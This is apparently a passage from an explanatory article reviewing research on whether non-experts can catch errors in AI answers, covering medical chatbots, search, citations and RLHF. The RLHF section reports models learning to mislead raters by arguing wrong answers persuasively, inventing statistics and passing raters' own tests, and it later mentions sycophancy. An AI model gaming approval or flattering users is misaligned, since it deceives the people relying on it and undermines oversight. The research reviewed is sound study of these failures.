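Second, the physicians may have rated the AI answers too harshly. Shekar and colleagues later compared physicians who knew which answers came from an AI, including three of the original four, with six others who did not. Those who knew rated the AI answers significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the others found no significant difference. Some answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew an AI had written them.

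Third, the doctors' answers were a weak baseline for trust. They were often terse and untidy (one begins "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways"), and participants found them significantly harder to understand than either group of AI answers. The gap between 4.06 and 3.85 was not statistically significant, and it may reflect the doctors' writing more than people's trust in bad advice.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that people were much better at detecting wrong answers. The researchers used Genspark, an AI service, to write 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They judged the advice accurate in ten and inaccurate in five, but did not have clinicians check it. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, rated how much they agreed that each piece of advice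 was accurate.

Across all the exchanges, participants disagreed 58% of the time when the advice was inaccurate and 14% of the time when it was accurate, which gives discrimination of 0.44. Disagreement with inaccurate advice varied widely. When the chatbot told someone with worsening heartburn to ignore it because "heartburn is never dangerous", 77% disagreed. When it attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, only 42% disagreed and 36% thought the advice was accurate.

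The study also varied the chatbot's tone, which made little difference to how confident it seemed. On a seven-point scale of perceived confidence, exchanges written to sound confident averaged 4.9 and tentative ones 5.0. Accuracy mattered more, with accurate advice averaging 5.4 and inaccurate advice 4.0. Participants may have judged whether the advice made sense and then described sensible advice as confident. In the quiz experiments, by contrast, a plain "I am not sure" at the start of an answer clearly lowered people's trust. A "probably" in the middle of a sentence may be too easy to miss to have the same effect.

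Disclaimers were no more dependable. Depending on the exchange, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when the advice carried a disclaimer, and the range was about as wide when it did not. The study cannot isolate the effect of tone or disclaimers because the wording of the disclaimers varied and every participant saw the exchanges in the same order.

A third medical experiment gave mixed results. For *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write deliberately false answers to health questions, such as that cold air and too many dairy products cause pneumonia. About three-quarters of the answers in the collection contained a planted error. The researchers recruited 30 British people with no medical background and 30 with a degree in medicine or health. Each participant judged whether each of 50 answers contained a hallucination and marked the false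 passage.

The laypeople scored 0.57 and the experts 0.70 on macro-F1, a measure that combines how many errors people catch with how often their verdicts are correct, where 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues also report macro-recall, *R*, the average of the share of wrong answers that people flagged and the share of right answers that they accepted. This can be turned into the measure of discrimination used here:

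$$R = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h - f = 2R - 1$$

Laypeople's discrimination was 0.50 on short questions that medical experts had written for a health website, such as what the symptoms of tonsillitis are. It was 0.22 on the public's questions about medicines, and only 0.08 on long questions that the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The people with medical training scored only 0.16 on the long questions, so some of the planted errors may have been unclear. But the long questions were also the most like what a worried person would type into a chatbot.

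### Why some readers catch more errors

The table compares these results with those from *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), an experiment that used GPT-5.1, a much newer OpenAI model. For Shekar and colleagues, "wrong" means low accuracy.

| Experiment | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | *h* − *f* |
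|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues (GPT-3) | 13% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Agarwal and colleagues (GPT-3.5), long questions from the public | not reported | not reported | 0.08 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, questions about medicines | not reported | not reported | 0.22 |
| Denecke and Gabarron (Genspark) | 58% | 14% | 0.44 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, short questions by experts | not reported | not reported | 0.50 |
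| Deutsch and Oca (GPT-5.1), trained students | 92% | 21% | 0.71 |

The size of the error probably explains much of the difference. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one with a small fabrication and one with a large one. In one case, the small fabrication changed a colour from white to pale violet, while the large one made it neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. Readers who were given no warning rated 25% of the answers with small fabrications as inaccurate, compared with 48% of those with large ones. Both versions answered the same questions, so the gap in ratings came from the errors. By this standard, many of the low-accuracy answers in the HealthTap experiment contained small errors, while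 telling a patient that heartburn is never dangerous was a large one.

Prior knowledge also matters. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students two right and two wrong solutions by GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course, so they were not really lay readers. They rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and 21% of the right ones. The model had given the same wrong answer to these two problems in most of 100 trials, so a student who asked it again would probably have seen the error repeated. The 92% is a rough figure because the study used only two wrong solutions and students from a single university.

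Similarly, most adults know something about fevers and chest pain, which may have helped participants in the Genspark experiment. Few know how two particular medicines interact. A test about everyday symptoms may therefore make non-experts seem better at spotting errors than they would be on the questions they most need help with.

People are poor judges of whether they know enough to judge an AI's answers. In the quiz experiments with GPT-3.5, participants who thought they knew a subject scored an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, which was not a significant difference. In the Genspark experiment, how people rated their own health literacy was not significantly linked to how much they trusted the advice. Among the engineering students, those who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. Those who were more confident of spotting hallucinations also tended to do worse,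 but that link was weaker and could be due to chance. Telling people to be careful only in fields they do not know may therefore not work, because they have to recognise those fields first.

Experiments also differ in how strongly they encourage suspicion. Participants in the HealthTap experiment imagined they were patients asking their own doctor, which probably made them less inclined to look for mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues told people what hallucinations were and asked them to find some. These readers still did badly on the long questions, so looking for errors cannot be enough if a reader does not know what is true.

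### Whether warnings help

A warning is the simplest way to make readers look for errors, but it could also make them doubt correct answers. Nahar and colleagues tested one in a study of 419 Americans. Each person read 18 answers, of which six were correct, six had small fabrications and six had large ones. About half saw a notice beside every answer saying that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", much like one ChatGPT carried at the time.

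The warning helped people tell correct answers from those with fabrications. It raised detection of small fabrications from 25% to 32% and of large ones from 48% to 57%. Ratings of correct answers hardly changed, averaging 3.98 out of 5 without the warning and 4.00 with it. The average rating gap between correct answers and those with small fabrications grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. If the warning had only made people more suspicious, they would have rated correct answers lower too.

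The improvement was modest, since readers who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of the small fabrications. The warning led people to press "dislike" more often on false answers, but it did not stop them from pressing "like" or sharing them. The questions were on general knowledge, where a reader prompted to think again may remember the truth. The researchers suggest that the warning worked because their participants were better than most people at telling true from false. The warning may help less when someone is reading about an unfamiliar drug.

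Even an effective warning cannot reveal a decline if it appears with every answer, because it looks the same whether the model is wrong one time in twenty or one time in five. The experiment was also short, with a median time of about 16 minutes, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

### Using a chatbot to make a medical decision

In all these experiments, someone else chose the question and the reader only judged the answer. Real users also decide what to tell the chatbot, and they can reply when something seems odd. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

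Each participant read one of ten descriptions, written by doctors, of a patient's symptoms and history. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the correct action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. One group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The other three groups each used a different AI model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+.

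When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

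The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out something the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, well below their rate with the full description.

Users lost more correct answers when they chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% would have been correct, so their judgement added less than five percentage points. This comparison tests whether users can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones in a realistic setting, and the result is close to that of the HealthTap experiment.

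The transcripts show how hard the task was. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. The second user could not see the first user's reply and had no reason to think the advice was unusual. A few people did better. One held back some symptoms and used them later to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from its mistakes.

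The trial also suggests that users may find it hard to notice changes in a model's quality. The models' scores on medical exam questions had little relation to how well people did when using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. If so much depends on what users say and which suggestions they keep, they might mistake the results of a moderately worse model for bad luck.

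All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. Later systems still make serious mistakes. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually to something less urgent, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

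Users may cause such errors and then be pleased with the answers. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots with simulated patients. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but gave less urgent advice once the patient said there was only a tiny amount of blood. *SIM-UT* argues that users are unlikely to report these failures because someone who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful. This is plausible, but the simulation could not test how real patients would react.

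### Whether trust falls when performance falls

People lower their opinion of an adviser when they can see a mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine having an ultrasound scan. Those who saw the technician make an error and repeat part of the scan rated the technician lower. But the AI in that study never made a mistake, and the technician's mistake was obvious to everyone.

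*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to long-term chatbot use. In four experiments, people had repeated exchanges with AI models that were either helpful or unhelpful. They learned to trust the helpful models more (67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unhelpful ones), but only when they received outside feedback on the models' accuracy.

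This fits the other experiments, in which readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader who can barely tell them apart learns almost nothing from seeing more answers, unless feedback on outcomes shows which ones were wrong.

A good reputation may further delay people's reaction to worse answers. In the fourth experiment, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a helpful track record raised trust in the AI more than trust in the human. If a company replaces its model with a worse one under the same name, users may keep trusting it because of the old model's answers.

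## Non-experts with a search engine

In most of these experiments, readers had only the answer and what they already knew, but in ordinary life they can also look things up. How far searching can replace expertise depends on the question. One well-known test uses questions written so that people could not find the answers by searching.

### Questions that resist searching

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, Rein says a major motive was the problem of how people can trust a model's work on tasks that need expertise they don't have.

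Specialists wrote the questions, and two groups tried to answer them. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they had identified, according to the benchmark site Steel.dev. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could use the web freely for more than half an hour per question. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

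These scores show roughly how well each group could check somebody else's answers. Suppose a person works out their own answer to each question and flags the model's answer whenever the two differ. Let *p* be the share of questions the person gets right. They flag a right answer whenever they are wrong themselves, so *f* = 1 − *p*. They miss a wrong answer only if they happen to choose the same wrong option. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, this happens (1 − *p*)/3 of the time, which gives:

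$$h - f = \left(1 - \frac{1-p}{3}\right) - (1 - p) = p - \frac{1-p}{3}$$

Discrimination is then 0.53 for the experts and 0.12 for the outsiders. If a model's errors rose from 10 to 20 in 100 answers, the experts would flag about five more answers. The outsiders would flag about one more, after searching for more than fifty hours.

A sample question on the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page suggests why searching helped so little. The question is which of four energy differences, all tiny powers of ten, would let someone clearly tell two energy levels apart. A physicist knows that the shorter a level lasts, the more blurred its energy is, so the gap has to be much larger than the blur. The answer itself may not be on any web page. An outsider can find the physicist's rule online in a minute, but only if they know to look for it, and they must then recognise that it applies and do the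 calculation.

Expertise may also change how people search. *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) found that, in technical searches, experts chose lower-ranked results more often than novices, although both groups preferred the top ones.

Models have since scored higher than both groups. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company no longer runs the test on new models. If non-experts who get 34% right overruled such a model whenever they disagreed with it, they would reject about fifty right answers for every wrong one they corrected. On questions like these, they would get more right by accepting the model's answer than by trusting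 their own research, so they also could not use that research to tell whether the model had gotten worse.

GPQA is an extreme case because its question writers wanted searching to fail. Many questions people ask a chatbot already have written answers.

### Search results beside an answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, measured how much searching helps with questions of that easier kind. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write correct answers to 54 general questions, as well as answers with a small fabrication and answers with a large one. Each of 560 Americans rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

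Search results helped people tell right answers from answers with small fabrications. Without them, people rated the right answers 0.32 points higher. The gap was 0.62 points for people who were shown Google's results and 0.74 for those who searched for themselves. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a warning widened the equivalent gap by only 0.18 points, though that experiment used different answers.

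People who searched still gave the small fabrications an average of about 3.4, closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate". About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, so people usually had the information to do better. A small fabrication can still be hard to catch, because much of the answer agrees with the search results and the reader has to notice the one detail that does not.

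The people who ran their own searches were the only group to rate right answers higher than the group without search results did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer, but note that the result needs to be replicated.

The participants also rated the model as a whole, on qualities such as competence, reliability and likability. Two-thirds of its answers were false in every group. People who had not searched gave it an average of 3.55 out of 5, while those who had seen search results gave it 3.34 and those who had run their own searches gave it 3.33. Checking lowered people's opinion of the model, but their average rating was still above the midpoint. A chatbot whose error rate rose from one in twenty to one in ten would give its users far less to notice.

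### Passages, explanations and links

Search results give a reader evidence to weigh, while a chatbot usually gives a conclusion and an argument for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using that year's ChatGPT. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. Some people saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages.

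Readers judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. The explanations took them one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But ChatGPT was right about only 78% of the claims, and readers mostly followed it even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 87% on the claims it got right and 35% on those it got wrong, where people with no help scored 49%. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

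A worse model would also affect the two kinds of help differently. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 78% to 59.5% when it judged the claims without the passages. Si and colleagues did not show readers those weaker explanations, but if readers had followed them at the same rates as before, their own accuracy would have fallen by almost ten points, to about 66%. People reading the passages would have stayed at 73%, because they were not relying on ChatGPT.

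Si and colleagues tried two remedies, showing readers ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, and showing them the passages together with the explanation. Both made readers less likely to believe ChatGPT when it was wrong, but neither made them significantly more accurate overall than showing the passages alone did.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to sources, which Si and colleagues had not studied. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, contradictions and sources affected whether people relied on it. They then gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had three links, in every combination.

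The table counts disagreement with the model as a flag. Some readers in Si and colleagues' experiment never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so for them the table shows how often their own verdict differed from ChatGPT's.

| What readers saw | Disagreed when the model was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | *h* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | | | |
| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.22 |
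| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.30 |
| Arguments for and against | 56% | 27% | 0.29 |
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 22% | 33% | −0.11 |
| Answer and explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.05 |
| Answer and links | 32% | 27% | 0.05 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

The negative figures mean that people doubted right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible. These figures should not be taken as typical, but they show that a decline can also look like an improvement when a model starts repeating misconceptions that its readers share.

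Links were the only addition that made people more likely to reject wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong. All the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

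People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did. They accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. One self-contradictory explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. In Si and colleagues' experiment, readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

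### What it takes to check a source

To check a cited claim, a reader may have to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. People easily assume that a claim that passes one check also passes the next. A working link shows only that a page exists, and a page can support a claim that specialists reject.

Non-experts can most easily check whether a cited source exists. This can expose invented cases and papers like those that have turned up in court filings and scientific work. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found hallucinations among both the citations that chatbots took from search results and those they produced from memory.

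*Support* takes more work to check, and current systems often fail to provide it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports by seven AI systems that search for documents and summarise them. It measured "smoothing", meaning conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

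A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading. On the four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high. The share was around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge may be too strict or too lenient. Models may reach misleading conclusions partly because they do not read their own sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

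*Truth* is the hardest to check. It can depend on work that the answer never mentions, and on how specialists weigh results that conflict.

An example from Singha Roy and colleagues shows all three. An AI-written report compared two ways of building image generators. One turns a picture into a series of codes, called tokens, and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts text. The other, called diffusion, starts from random noise and gradually cleans it up, as the program Stable Diffusion does. The report concluded that the token approach "appears more promising" than one centred on Stable Diffusion, and its sources included a 2024 paper on Emu3, a token-based model.

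Anyone can search for the Emu3 paper and find it, so the citation passes the existence check.

A reader has to open the paper to check whether it supports the report's conclusion. The paper reports that people preferred Emu3's pictures to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and a non-expert might reasonably stop there. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of how well pictures match their descriptions. Results in another paper cited in the report suggest that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. A patient non-expert could find all this and see that the report was too confident, but only by reading on after finding support and understanding what GenEval measures.

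The patient reader still would not know which approach is more promising. The answer depends on whether human preference or GenEval is the better guide, whether the models had similar resources, and what researchers have learned since 2024. The cited papers are not enough to settle this, and a specialist might well have a firm view that isn't in any of them. An overstated conclusion could also turn out to be true.

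These differences affect which declines a non-expert could catch. If a model began inventing more references, a user who regularly opened the links would soon find more that didn't work. If it exaggerated what real papers show, the user would have to read them closely to notice. If it chose respectable papers on the losing side of a scientific dispute, every citation could pass both checks.

### How often people open the sources

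As in the surveys described earlier, most people in *Is That Clear?* (2026) said they check AI's work. Of the 180 people, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves.

Records of people's behavior look very different. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults shared their browsing data. They made 68,879 Google searches in a month, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* show that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

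At that rate, someone who saw ten summaries a day would open a cited source about once every ten days. Many searches are too trivial to check, and people can verify a summary by other means, so the figure does not mean that 99% of people never check. Searches that produce summaries may also differ from those that do not, so the summaries may not cause the whole gap between 8% and 15%.

People seem to open more sources when their task is to judge accuracy, but still not many. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate. The study was very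 small, but Kim and colleagues found something similar with 308 people. Theta gave each person links on four questions, but 189 people never opened one, and 45 opened at least one on all four.

Time is probably one reason. Chatbots give between one and eight citations per answer on average, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. Readers in Si and colleagues' study needed two and a half minutes to check one claim against passages already in front of them. Checking eight citations at that speed would take 20 minutes, which is a long time for someone who used a chatbot to save time.

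People in Kim and colleagues' experiment also did not know when to check a source. When there was no explanation, they opened one for 28% of Theta's right answers and 28% of its wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that when Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open more links. Theta gave a wrong answer with links 616 times, and people both opened a source and rejected the answer in only about 57 of those cases.

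## When human approval trains the model: the RLHF experiment and the GPT-4o rollback

In these experiments, a wrong answer misled only the reader who accepted it. But AI companies also train their models on people's judgements of answers. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common.

### How ratings shape a model

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not make it good at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly began with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida and a deadline under an internet gambling law.

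**Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or **RLHF**, is a common way to turn such a model into a useful assistant. It usually has four steps:

1. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. The model answers many questions, and people rate the answers or choose the better of two.
3. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the **reward model**, to predict people's ratings.
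4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody in this process has to know whether an answer is right. Suppose raters approve every answer they do not flag. A right answer then earns approval 1 − *f* of the time, where *f* is the false-alarm rate, and a wrong one earns it 1 − *h* of the time, where *h* is the hit rate. The advantage of being right is the difference:

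$$(1 - f) - (1 - h) = h - f$$

This is the raters' discrimination. When it is zero, an answer that only looks right earns as much as one that is right.

The table compares two ways a hypothetical model could change during training. The model initially gets 50 of 100 hard questions right, and raters flag 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. In the first case, it gets ten more questions right. In the second, it gets no more right, but its wrong answers become so convincing that raters flag them no more often than right ones.

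| | Before | Ten more right | Wrong answers more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Right answers approved | 42.5 | 51 | 42.5 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 16 | 42.5 |
| **All approvals** | **62.5** | **67** | **85** |

The model gains 22.5 approvals by becoming more convincing, five times as many as it would gain by getting ten more answers right. It is wrong as often as before, and the raters now accept more than twice as many of its errors. But they would see suspect answers fall from 37.5 to 15 and reasonably conclude that the model had improved a great deal.

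The model does not have to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. RLHF can also make a model more accurate. If raters catch most errors, or the model can easily find the right answer, being right may be the simplest way to get approval. The risk is greatest on questions that the model cannot answer and the rater cannot check.

### What happened to the raters in an experiment

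Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. They used two tasks for which they already had the correct answers. In the first, the model was given a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

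The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already removed recruits who were careless or simply agreed with the model. These raters lacked time more than knowledge, but like non-experts they had to decide without being able to check everything.

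The researchers tried three kinds of reward. For the reading task, a "task-specific" reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar answers, while a "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The researchers did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

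For each task, raters then judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version produced each answer. Training made raters approve more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
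| Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the last row the false-positive rate. It is 1 − *h*, the share of errors that raters miss, not the false-alarm rate *f*. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

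After training with the task-specific reward, the raters made mistaken verdicts more than 50% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. About half the reading answers were right, so discrimination is one minus twice the share of mistaken verdicts. It fell from roughly 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward and from roughly 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

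The raters' comments help explain why. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters could catch the contradiction. After training, it argued more consistently for its wrong answers, so there were fewer contradictions to catch. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more persuasively after. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

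The programs changed in a similar way. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and their code was harder to read. On one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and was clearly organised, so its mistake was easy to find. The one written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it looked better because it passed all of the rater's own tests.

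As a control, the researchers trained the models with a reward for correctness, based on the known answers or the full set of tests. The models' answers became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the other rewards, which supports the view that the flawed rewards caused the problem. However, the control result for the reading task is hard to interpret. The reward there did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its arguments were often unconvincing and raters chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer.

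Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, did not compare raters of different ability, and asked them only whether each answer was right. Raters might have been harder to fool if they had given more detailed feedback. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### How realistic the training was

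Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised the most serious doubts about the experiment. They examined its code and reported two major flaws in the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. First, the software cut each reading passage to under 500 tokens before the model received it. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers. In the programming tasks, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

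When the team reran the original training for the general reward, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, almost every time and arguing for it. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or on the wording of its instructions.

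Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information on purpose, because human raters cannot read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentioned this, and that the human judges in the earlier work it followed had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but people in the original experiment still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three rewards and used no human raters, so they cannot say whether the remaining errors of their more accurate model would be easier or harder to spot. Even if those errors were as convincing as the ones in the original experiment, people might still be better off. Raters who accept 47% of the wrong answers from a model that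 is 49% accurate accept about 24 errors in every 100 answers, while raters who accept 70% of the wrong answers from a model that is 72% accurate accept about 20.

The flawed training also resembles a real situation, though a narrower one than Wen and colleagues had in mind. Neither the model nor the reward model scoring it had seen the passage. This is much like a chatbot answering a question beyond its ability for a user who cannot check the reply. The experiment shows what can happen if developers train on that user's approval alone, but not how much commercial training is like that, since companies also use experts and automatic tests.

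### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o provides evidence from a real product. Its problem was **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Raters can encourage it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

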